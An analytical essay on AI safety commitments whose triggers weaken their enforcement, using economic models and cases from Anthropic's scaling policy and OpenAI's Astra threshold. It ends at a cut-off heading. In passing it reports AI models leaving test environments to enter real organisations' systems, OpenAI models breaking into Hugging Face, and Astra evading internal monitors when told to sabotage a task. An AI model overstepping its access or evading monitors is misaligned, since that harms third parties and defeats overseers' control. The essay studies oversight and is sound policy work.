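# Safety commitments whose trigger conditions also weaken their enforcement

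## How the event that triggers a promise can disable its enforcement

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something burdensome if a stated event, called the trigger, occurs. Mining companies promise to clean up a site once the mine closes, and military allies promise to fight if someone attacks their partner. Since 2023, companies that build the most advanced AI models have made such promises too. Enforcement means detecting a breach and making the party that broke the promise bear a loss. In some conditional commitments, the trigger also weakens enforcement, so the promise is hardest to enforce when it comes due.

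A company might promise to pause development if its newest model proves able to help an amateur build a biological weapon. For years the promise requires nothing of the company, because no model comes close. A model that can do this is probably also the best the company has built for drug research, coding and much else, and customers would pay more for it than for anything the company has sold before. Rivals may be only months behind. The company would therefore have to pause when it has the most to lose by pausing.

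Real companies have signed similar promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 16 developers that signed safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024; *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. Many then published a frontier safety framework, a company policy that links dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting promises "if-then commitments". Some require only tighter security or closer monitoring, which, unlike a pause, a company can afford while it continues to sell the model.

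A self-weakening commitment is a promise whose trigger also lowers the chance that it is enforced. The term is not standard, but economists noticed the problem long ago. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) listed promises to be "steadfast in crisis" among those that are difficult or impossible to enforce. He wrote that people therefore leave such promises out of contracts or enforce them only when the violation is flagrant and undisputed.

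### When a party keeps its promise

The economic theory of crime supplies a simple test. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler put the deterrent side into money: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100. The same arithmetic works for promises. Let g be the gain from breaking the promise, q the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach, and L the loss that the breaker can be made to bear. Breaking the promise brings g and costs L with probability q, so on average it pays g − q × L. A party that cares only about this balance keeps its promise when

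q × L ≥ g

The test ignores conscience and attitudes to risk, though it can account for some of what it seems to leave out. If managers would hate to break their word, g is smaller, and if the penalty takes away the promise-breaker's profits, L is larger. The test cannot account for a dispute about what the promise required.

The invented numbers below show how the three quantities work together. Before the trigger occurs, the company does not have to pause. It has only lesser duties, such as testing its models and reporting the results, and it gains 20 by skimping on them. After the trigger occurs, the company breaches its promise by continuing when it should have paused.

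| Situation | g | q | L | q × L | Does the company keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 20 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Only the gain rises | 200 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | No |
| Only the chance of punishment falls | 20 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Only the loss falls | 20 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Chance and loss both fall | 20 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | No |
| After the trigger: all three change | 200 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | No |

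With these figures, the rise in the gain is enough by itself to make breaking the promise profitable. The lower chance of punishment and the smaller loss do so only in combination. After the trigger, better detection alone would not deter the company, because even certain punishment would cost it 50, against a gain of 200. If the chance of punishment stayed at 0.3, the loss would have to reach about 667 to offset the gain.

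This problem doesn't show up in averages. Suppose the trigger occurs in 10% of cases. The average gain from a breach is then 38 and the average expected penalty is 73.5, so an auditor who used averages would conclude that the penalty is nearly twice as large as it needs to be. The company would also have kept its promise in 90% of cases, despite breaking it every time a pause was due.

A high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that the promises were easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states mostly comply although almost nobody punishes violations, and had inferred that punishment matters little. In their model of two states that cut tariffs, the threat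 of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Downs and colleagues compared shallow treaties with deep ones, but a single conditional commitment can contain a shallow duty before the trigger and a deep one afterwards. Years of compliance with the shallow duty are poor evidence of compliance with the deep one.

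### Racing pressure and the gain from a breach

Racing pressure is the disadvantage that a developer or state expects if it slows down while its rivals do not. It mainly affects g. A company that pauses alone loses the sales of its best model and perhaps its place in the market, and these losses are larger when the model is more capable.

Economists have seen this pattern in cartels, whose members promise each other to keep prices high. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) found that members are often most tempted to undercut the others when demand is high, because cheating can then capture the most sales. A well-run cartel therefore requires less of its members in a boom, letting prices fall to reduce the gain from cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner found the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s consistent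 with this. AI companies could not copy this remedy without defeating the purpose of a safety commitment, which has to require the most of them exactly when they are most tempted to break it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms can develop their models, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge. In one equilibrium, the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the two firms are level, both pause while their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety knowledge, but both race beyond that point. Restraint therefore breaks down where the danger is greatest, even though both firms act rationally. At intermediate levels of hazard, there is a second equilibrium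 in which both firms race throughout. Faster safety research does not remove this equilibrium, even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their models.

There is less experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, worth one step, or unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that a higher ceiling would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. In every version of an analysis they had not planned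 in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because being further ahead reduced unsafe play significantly when the analysis accounted for a player's first move (p = 0.048) but not when it didn't (p = 0.113). Players had made no promises and faced no outside enforcer, so the experiment bears only on the temptation. Still, it suggests that a rival's conduct can influence people more than a larger expected loss does, which counts against trying to fix the test by raising L.

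Racing can also lower q. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race promotes secrecy, and that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Secrecy makes a breach harder to detect. Fear of a foreign rival gives a government a reason not to enforce the promise, since it may not want its own leading company to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that testing models for danger loses much of its value if developers cannot hold back when the results are bad. Even a company that detects its trigger perfectly might then fail to act on it.

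### Insolvency and wrong-way risk

A company that has run out of money cannot pay a fine, compensate victims or clean up a site. Insolvency lowers L, because a court can order any sum but collect only what is left. If a company owes 100 and has assets worth 50, L is 50. The problem is worst when the trigger is the company's failure, or an accident large enough to cause it. For example, a mine often closes because it no longer makes money, and the duty to restore the land begins when it closes.

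Bankers call this pattern wrong-way risk, the risk that a counterparty (the other side of a deal) owes the most when it is least able to pay. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), a chapter of the international rules for banks, distinguishes two forms. General wrong-way risk arises when counterparties become more likely to default as conditions in the wider market change. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the nature of a bank's transactions with one counterparty causes the amount it owes the bank to rise along with its probability of default.

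The standard example of the specific form is a company that sells put options on its own shares. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, say $100. If the share trades at $90, the company owes the buyer $10. If it trades at $5, the company owes $95, but a company whose shares have fallen that far may be bankrupt and unable to pay.

Bank regulators deal with this by not relying on averages. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) require banks that use their own risk models to test, at least quarterly, what happens if exposures and the creditworthiness of counterparties deteriorate together. A stricter rule covers some credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. If the seller of the swap is legally connected to that borrower and the bank has identified specific wrong-way risk, the bank must calculate its exposure as though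 the borrower were already in liquidation and assume that it will recover nothing from the seller. Applied to safety promises, the rule would be to estimate q, L and g on the assumption that the trigger has already occurred, which hardly anyone does when reading a company's safety policy. Banks have also been slow to improve. The Basel Committee's *Final guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (December 2024) still aimed to correct "long-standing industry weaknesses" in how banks handle counterparties generally.

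### A shift of power from the enforcer to the promiser

The trigger may also make the promiser stronger than whoever is meant to enforce the promise. A company with a model far ahead of all others has more money for lawyers and lobbying. The government may also be a customer, and if it relies on the model for defence, it will hesitate to order the model switched off. This mainly lowers q, because an enforcer can see a breach clearly and still not dare to punish it. L falls as well if the company can easily absorb the only penalties left. Political scientists have modelled the same problem between states whose relative strength is changing.

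Evidence that this has happened in AI is mostly indirect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, and points out how easily that enforcement can vanish. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but Donald Trump rescinded it after the change of president. No model had crossed a threshold, so the episode shows that enforcement can weaken overnight, but not that a trigger can cause this.

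An enforcer's dependence on the company for information is easier to document. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own model evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had left a test environment and entered real organisations' systems without authorisation. The search used company records, which an outside enforcer can read only if the company shares them. That dependence is likely to grow as models become more capable and more of the work moves inside the company.

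### Why a sincere promise can stop being the best course

A promise can fail this way even if it was made in good faith. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best plan when a government announces it may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Their plainest example is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built. If people believed a government's announcement that it would never pay for dams and levees, they would build elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses stand, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build, and the government then protects them. Even a government that wanted only the public good would act this way. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a related promise never to bail out flood victims, which the public discounts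 because a bailout is desirable once the water has receded.

The mathematics shows where the inconsistency comes from. Let π₂ be the government's later policy, x₁ what people do beforehand in the expectation of it, x₂ what they do afterwards, and S the welfare of society. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how people respond. When the later period arrives, the government chooses π₂ so that

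∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan made at the outset satisfies a different condition, with one more term on the left:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do before it takes effect. By the later period people have already acted, so the government no longer has a reason to count that effect. The two conditions therefore agree only if the term is zero. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem arises even if the government correctly weighs the entire future at every step. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the result also holds without any conflict of interest, in a society of identical households.

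An AI company that promises a pause is in a similar position. Early on, the promise persuades regulators to hold off, attracts cautious researchers, and makes customers feel safer. By the time the company reaches the threshold that triggers the pause, it has received most of these benefits but has yet to bear the losses from pausing. Concern for its reputation may still lead it to pause, depending on how much future business it expects to lose by breaking the promise.

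Patents show the difference between time inconsistency and self-weakening. Kydland and Prescott use them as a second example of time inconsistency. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, so the government has a reason to break its promise of patent protection. Yet inventors rely on patents. An invention does not weaken the courts that enforce its patent, and the government would have to change the law in public to escape its promise. A time-inconsistent promise can hold if its enforcement stays intact, but it is much less likely to hold if the event that creates the wish to escape also disables the courts, the fine or the inspector.

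### Vague and insincere promises

Many safety promises are weak for more ordinary reasons, such as vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. The best four reached 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Nobody can say what would count as a breach of that wording, so q is low both before and after the trigger. Clearer drafting would help here, but not when a promise is already clear and its penalty disappears along with the company's money. Some of the vagueness may itself result from the trigger problem, if the drafters foresaw the pressure and left themselves a way out.

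A self-weakening promise differs from an insincere one because the promiser may intend to keep it. More honest signatories would help only to the extent that their honesty outlasts the pressure. A self-weakening promise also differs from one that has no enforcement at any time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the safety framework they had promised. Publishing a document takes little effort and no dangerous model was preventing it, so their failure suggests that q × L was low from the start.

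*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor binds itself to, so that it either can't back out or would be significantly worse off if it did. It calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. By that definition, a promise whose trigger also weakens its enforcement can be a commitment when it is signed and stop being one when the trigger occurs, even though its wording stays the same. Others may still believe for some time that the actor will follow through.

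### Five views on what to do

Some people think a company should promise only what its rivals will match, so they favour a competitor clause, which makes a company's safety duty depend on what its rivals do. Others want a company to commit itself without waiting for anyone else. Sceptics of voluntary promises reply that only law can make companies keep them. Another approach is to put money and assets out of the company's reach in advance, either in escrow, where a third party holds them and releases them only on agreed conditions, or through financial assurance, meaning a bond, trust, guarantee or insurance policy that pays if the responsible firm cannot. The most pessimistic view is that only a self-enforcing agreement lasts, meaning one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Much of the disagreement is about factual questions, such as whether promises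 between states fail because breaches stay hidden or because no one punishes visible ones, whether rules on leaving an agreement still hold once a party has reason to leave, and whether money set aside survives the failure of the firm. Verification, in which others establish whether a trigger has occurred or a promise is being kept, may come too late to matter. This may be so even with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside an AI company with access like that of employees. *Who Can Say No?* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators. It is also unclear whether making the trigger earlier or automatic would solve the problem or only cause it to arise at a different point.

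## What AI companies promised, and what happened when the conditions arrived

AI companies have made several promises that take effect only if AI becomes very powerful or very profitable. The table lists four of them and one proposal that would work the same way. Only Anthropic's pause commitment and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have come close to making a company stop work on a model.

| Promise | Trigger | How the trigger weakens the promise | Outcome |
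|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause (2018) | A safety-minded rival comes close to building AGI | Stepping aside costs most when the prize is near | OpenAI left it out of its 2026 principles |
| OpenAI's cap on investor returns (2019) | Returns reach the cap | The more OpenAI earns, the more investors gain if the cap goes | OpenAI removed it in 2025 |
| The Windfall Clause (2020) | Profits reach a sizeable share of world output | The company may outgrow the courts and governments that would enforce it | Still a proposal |
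| Anthropic's pause commitment (2023) | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Rivals carry on, and Anthropic itself must declare the trigger | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | A model reaches "Critical" capability | A halt delays OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI judges its own compliance | OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, then released the model |

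### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It left the details to later agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

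The Charter doesn't specify who judges whether that trigger has occurred. OpenAI would have to conclude that a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and will probably succeed within two years. A company can put off those conclusions for a long time without lying to anyone. Meanwhile, the gain from continuing to compete grows, because if a rival is close to AGI, OpenAI is probably not far behind and would give up its own chance of getting there first by stepping aside.

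OpenAI's later statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival. The Charter still contained the clause in June. Nobody can show that the trigger occurred, or therefore that OpenAI broke its promise. The clause was also vague from the start, so OpenAI's reported retreat from it is only weak evidence that a trigger can disable a promise.

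### Promises about very large profits

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

Such a cap costs investors nothing until the company succeeds on an enormous scale. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and the cap was $1 billion. Removing the cap would be worth $100 million to the investor if the stake would otherwise pay $1.1 billion, and $4 billion if it would otherwise pay $5 billion. The pressure to remove the cap comes from people whose money the company needs, and it grows with the success the cap was meant to govern.

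OpenAI removed its profit cap when it restructured in October 2025. In May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that a capped structure made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers. His reason was competition, but the cap was meant to restrain OpenAI whether or not it had rivals.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that left the non-profit in control of the new for-profit company. But the two boards have almost the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board. If the non-profit ever has to hold the company to a costly promise, most of its directors will be enforcing that promise against a company they also direct.

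O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Signing early would be cheap, because each company thinks it unlikely that it will ever earn so much. The proposal measures these profits as a share of the world's economic output, 1% of which is more than $1 trillion a year.

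A company with that income could easily become more powerful than its enforcers, and it might be able to move its profits out of a court's reach. Unlike OpenAI's cap, a clause like this could give outside beneficiaries a contract to sue on, which would make the clause harder to renegotiate quietly. No company has yet had to pay, so it is unknown whether a court could still collect.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

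Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic had at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet follow the safety procedures for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy, which it was adopting unilaterally.

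Under the first version, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method), and every three months regardless. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the real danger was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. If a warning proved sound and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

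Two provisions addressed the pressure Anthropic would face when a trigger condition was met. Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause. It also refused to treat a risk as acceptable merely because other companies' models posed it too, since that would invite a race to the bottom. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. However, Anthropic's board could amend any part of the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, as long as the company recorded the change before it took effect.

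The board used that power several times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective that October, kept the pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced the sixfold margin with more general requirements and allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three. It also widened the exception, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

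The wider exception appears in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A careless rival catching up, an ordinary event in a race, could now release Anthropic from a duty that only an extreme emergency would have loosened in 2023. The section on pausing no longer mentioned finances, and Anthropic committed only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

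Anthropic made two more changes shortly before the first serious trigger. On 31 March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. Anthropic argued that capabilities did not fall neatly into levels, and that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, rather than theft by staff. Even if these reasons are sound, a company that can change its promise as the trigger approaches can reduce what it has to do without breaking the promise.

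Even so, Anthropic kept the central promise at ASL-3. It could no longer show that the risk of a model helping novices to make biological or chemical weapons was low, so it acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. It built classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. He led the later rewrite of the policy, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the old version's benefits.

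Anthropic (2026) described the cost of these safeguards as reasonable. The duty to implement them was shallow, meaning that it required little change in behavior, like the duties in the treaties that Downs and colleagues studied. Compliance with it is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would have paused.

### How version 3.0 dropped the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only under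 conditions that involve its competitors, such as when it has a clear lead over them.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor repeated, that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". The company withdrew its promise because of pressure it expected, before any threshold had required it to pause.

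In its announcement, Anthropic added that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had hoped and that governments had been slow to act. It also said that some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build, citing a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic chose to restructure the policy before reaching those levels. It decided against defining them so loosely that it would easily meet them, because it thought this would defeat the purpose.

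Karnofsky, writing in his own name, gives a franker account. Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

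His account shows that if the company that bears a duty also decides whether the trigger has occurred, a heavier duty gives it a stronger reason to decide that it hasn't. This weakness is separate from any problem with fines or courts. Deciding that the trigger hasn't occurred also makes a breach less likely to be detected, because officially no duty is in force. Making a promise more demanding can therefore make it less likely to take effect.

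Karnofsky says design flaws were the main reason for the rewrite. Some of them do not depend on rivals. For example, he worries that the old policy drew effort towards protecting model weights at the expense of more ordinary security. But racing pressure was the deciding factor for the pause, since he also writes that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same.

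People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Karnofsky writes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. That describes the 2025 footnote well, but it is a poor description of the 2023 text, whose exception for a rogue state was far narrower. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not.

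Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later agreed with it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise that nobody expects the company to honour. If Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Karnofsky also considered waiting until the company needed the exception, but he feared that other developers would conclude they could scrap such commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

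In the terms of the earlier test, the change still reduced the loss Anthropic would suffer by carrying on. Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic will not face the same outcry for admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending the release. Anthropic also used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

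### OpenAI's Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also made safety commitments conditional on a model's capabilities. It set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

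OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A company can specify a standard much faster than it can meet one. But another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a written standard alone would not be enough to resume work. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such questions, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

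In July 2026, before OpenAI announced that any model might be Critical, some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. Astra, its next major model, was not involved.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It tightened its security controls and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models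 because of cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) was still on hold, along with a significant number of Astra workloads. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated Astra Critical, the company's first model to receive that rating, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and planned to open its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first.

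### What OpenAI paused and what it had promised to pause

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Different periods; OpenAI cleared each workload separately | The Hugging Face incident |
| Some training of its newest models, including some for Astra | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
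| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August; a significant part was still on hold on 18 August | Astra's possible Critical capability |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A higher bar for safety and security, with no single cause given |

The two-week training pause drew the most attention, but it was not the halt that the framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause alongside the commitment to stop development at the Critical threshold, which makes the two easy to confuse. OpenAI's own accounts of the pause differ somewhat. On 18 August it said the pause was a response to both the incident and the evidence about Astra, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it wrote that it had paused certain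 training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems. The later account is more specific, so the pause is poor evidence that the threshold worked.

The evidence is better for the Astra workloads. OpenAI stopped them on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and it cited the framework. It also extended monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluation, to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that, across its models, monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

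But this fell far short of halting development. Work on Astra continued wherever it met the new controls, and smaller training runs went ahead while the largest was on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it did more in August than it had promised. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule that level out. But by the time it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the large run had been going for four days and OpenAI had already decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so on this reading a full halt was not required in either month.

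OpenAI also missed its own deadline. In April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. The company already had a Critical model waiting for release while it was working out what such a model required.

OpenAI's tests of Astra gave some grounds for confidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to sabotage a task.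 The release relied on monitoring as one of its safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this finding, but the company itself decided that the finding should not prevent the release.

### Why one company paused and the other withdrew its promise

In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier AI company would unilaterally pause or slow development by a significant amount because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI then held back its largest training run for weeks. Whether the delay refutes him depends on what counts as significant, but it is evidence against the view that companies ignore these thresholds when they reach them.

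Anthropic's promise was much harder to keep than OpenAI's. Anthropic expected its higher thresholds to require protection against state attackers, which might have meant years without a new frontier model. OpenAI could resume as soon as it was satisfied with standards it wrote itself, which took weeks. OpenAI's conduct is therefore what the earlier test predicts for a promise that is easy to keep, and it gives little reason to expect that the company would stop for a year.

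The Hugging Face incident had also put OpenAI's safety practices under public scrutiny just before the Astra finding, which made it harder than usual for the company to carry on as normal. OpenAI had selfish reasons to improve its security too, since a model that breaks into another company's systems could attack OpenAI's own. A Critical finding with no such incident just before it would better test whether the threshold can slow a company by itself.

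Anthropic changed its policy before any threshold required a pause, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. It followed its own amendment procedure and explained the change publicly, so this would not count as a broken promise, but the result is much the same as a breach for anyone who had relied on the pause. An outside body enforcing the policy as written could not have prevented the change, because the policy allowed Anthropic's board to amend it.

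An outside judge might have made more difference at OpenAI. Its most capable model was awaiting release when the company itself decided whether a model that "cannot be ruled out" as Critical should count as Critical, and whether training under tighter security was still "further development".

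## The view that a company should promise only what its rivals will match

When Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, it adopted duties that depend on what its rivals do. People who favour such competitor clauses argue from the total risk that all developers create. Suppose a careful company creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and two careless rivals create 3% each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to about 6%. But its customers, investors and researchers may then move to the rivals, and if that raises the risk from each rival to 4%, the total becomes about 8%, which is higher than if the company had not paused.

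Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defends a version of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety research. But he proposes three steps, and Anthropic commits to taking only the first, admitting embedded evaluators, without waiting for others to act. The second, limits on the speed of unchecked progress, requires companies in democratic countries to act together, and the third requires coordination with authoritarian governments.

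Supporters also think that a promise the company won't keep is worse than no promise. Such a promise may persuade legislators that a law is less necessary, and it may lead researchers to join the company. If the company abandons the promise when the danger arrives, it may be too late to pass a law. Williams and Freund accepted Anthropic's change for a similar reason, but they still fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

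### The three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

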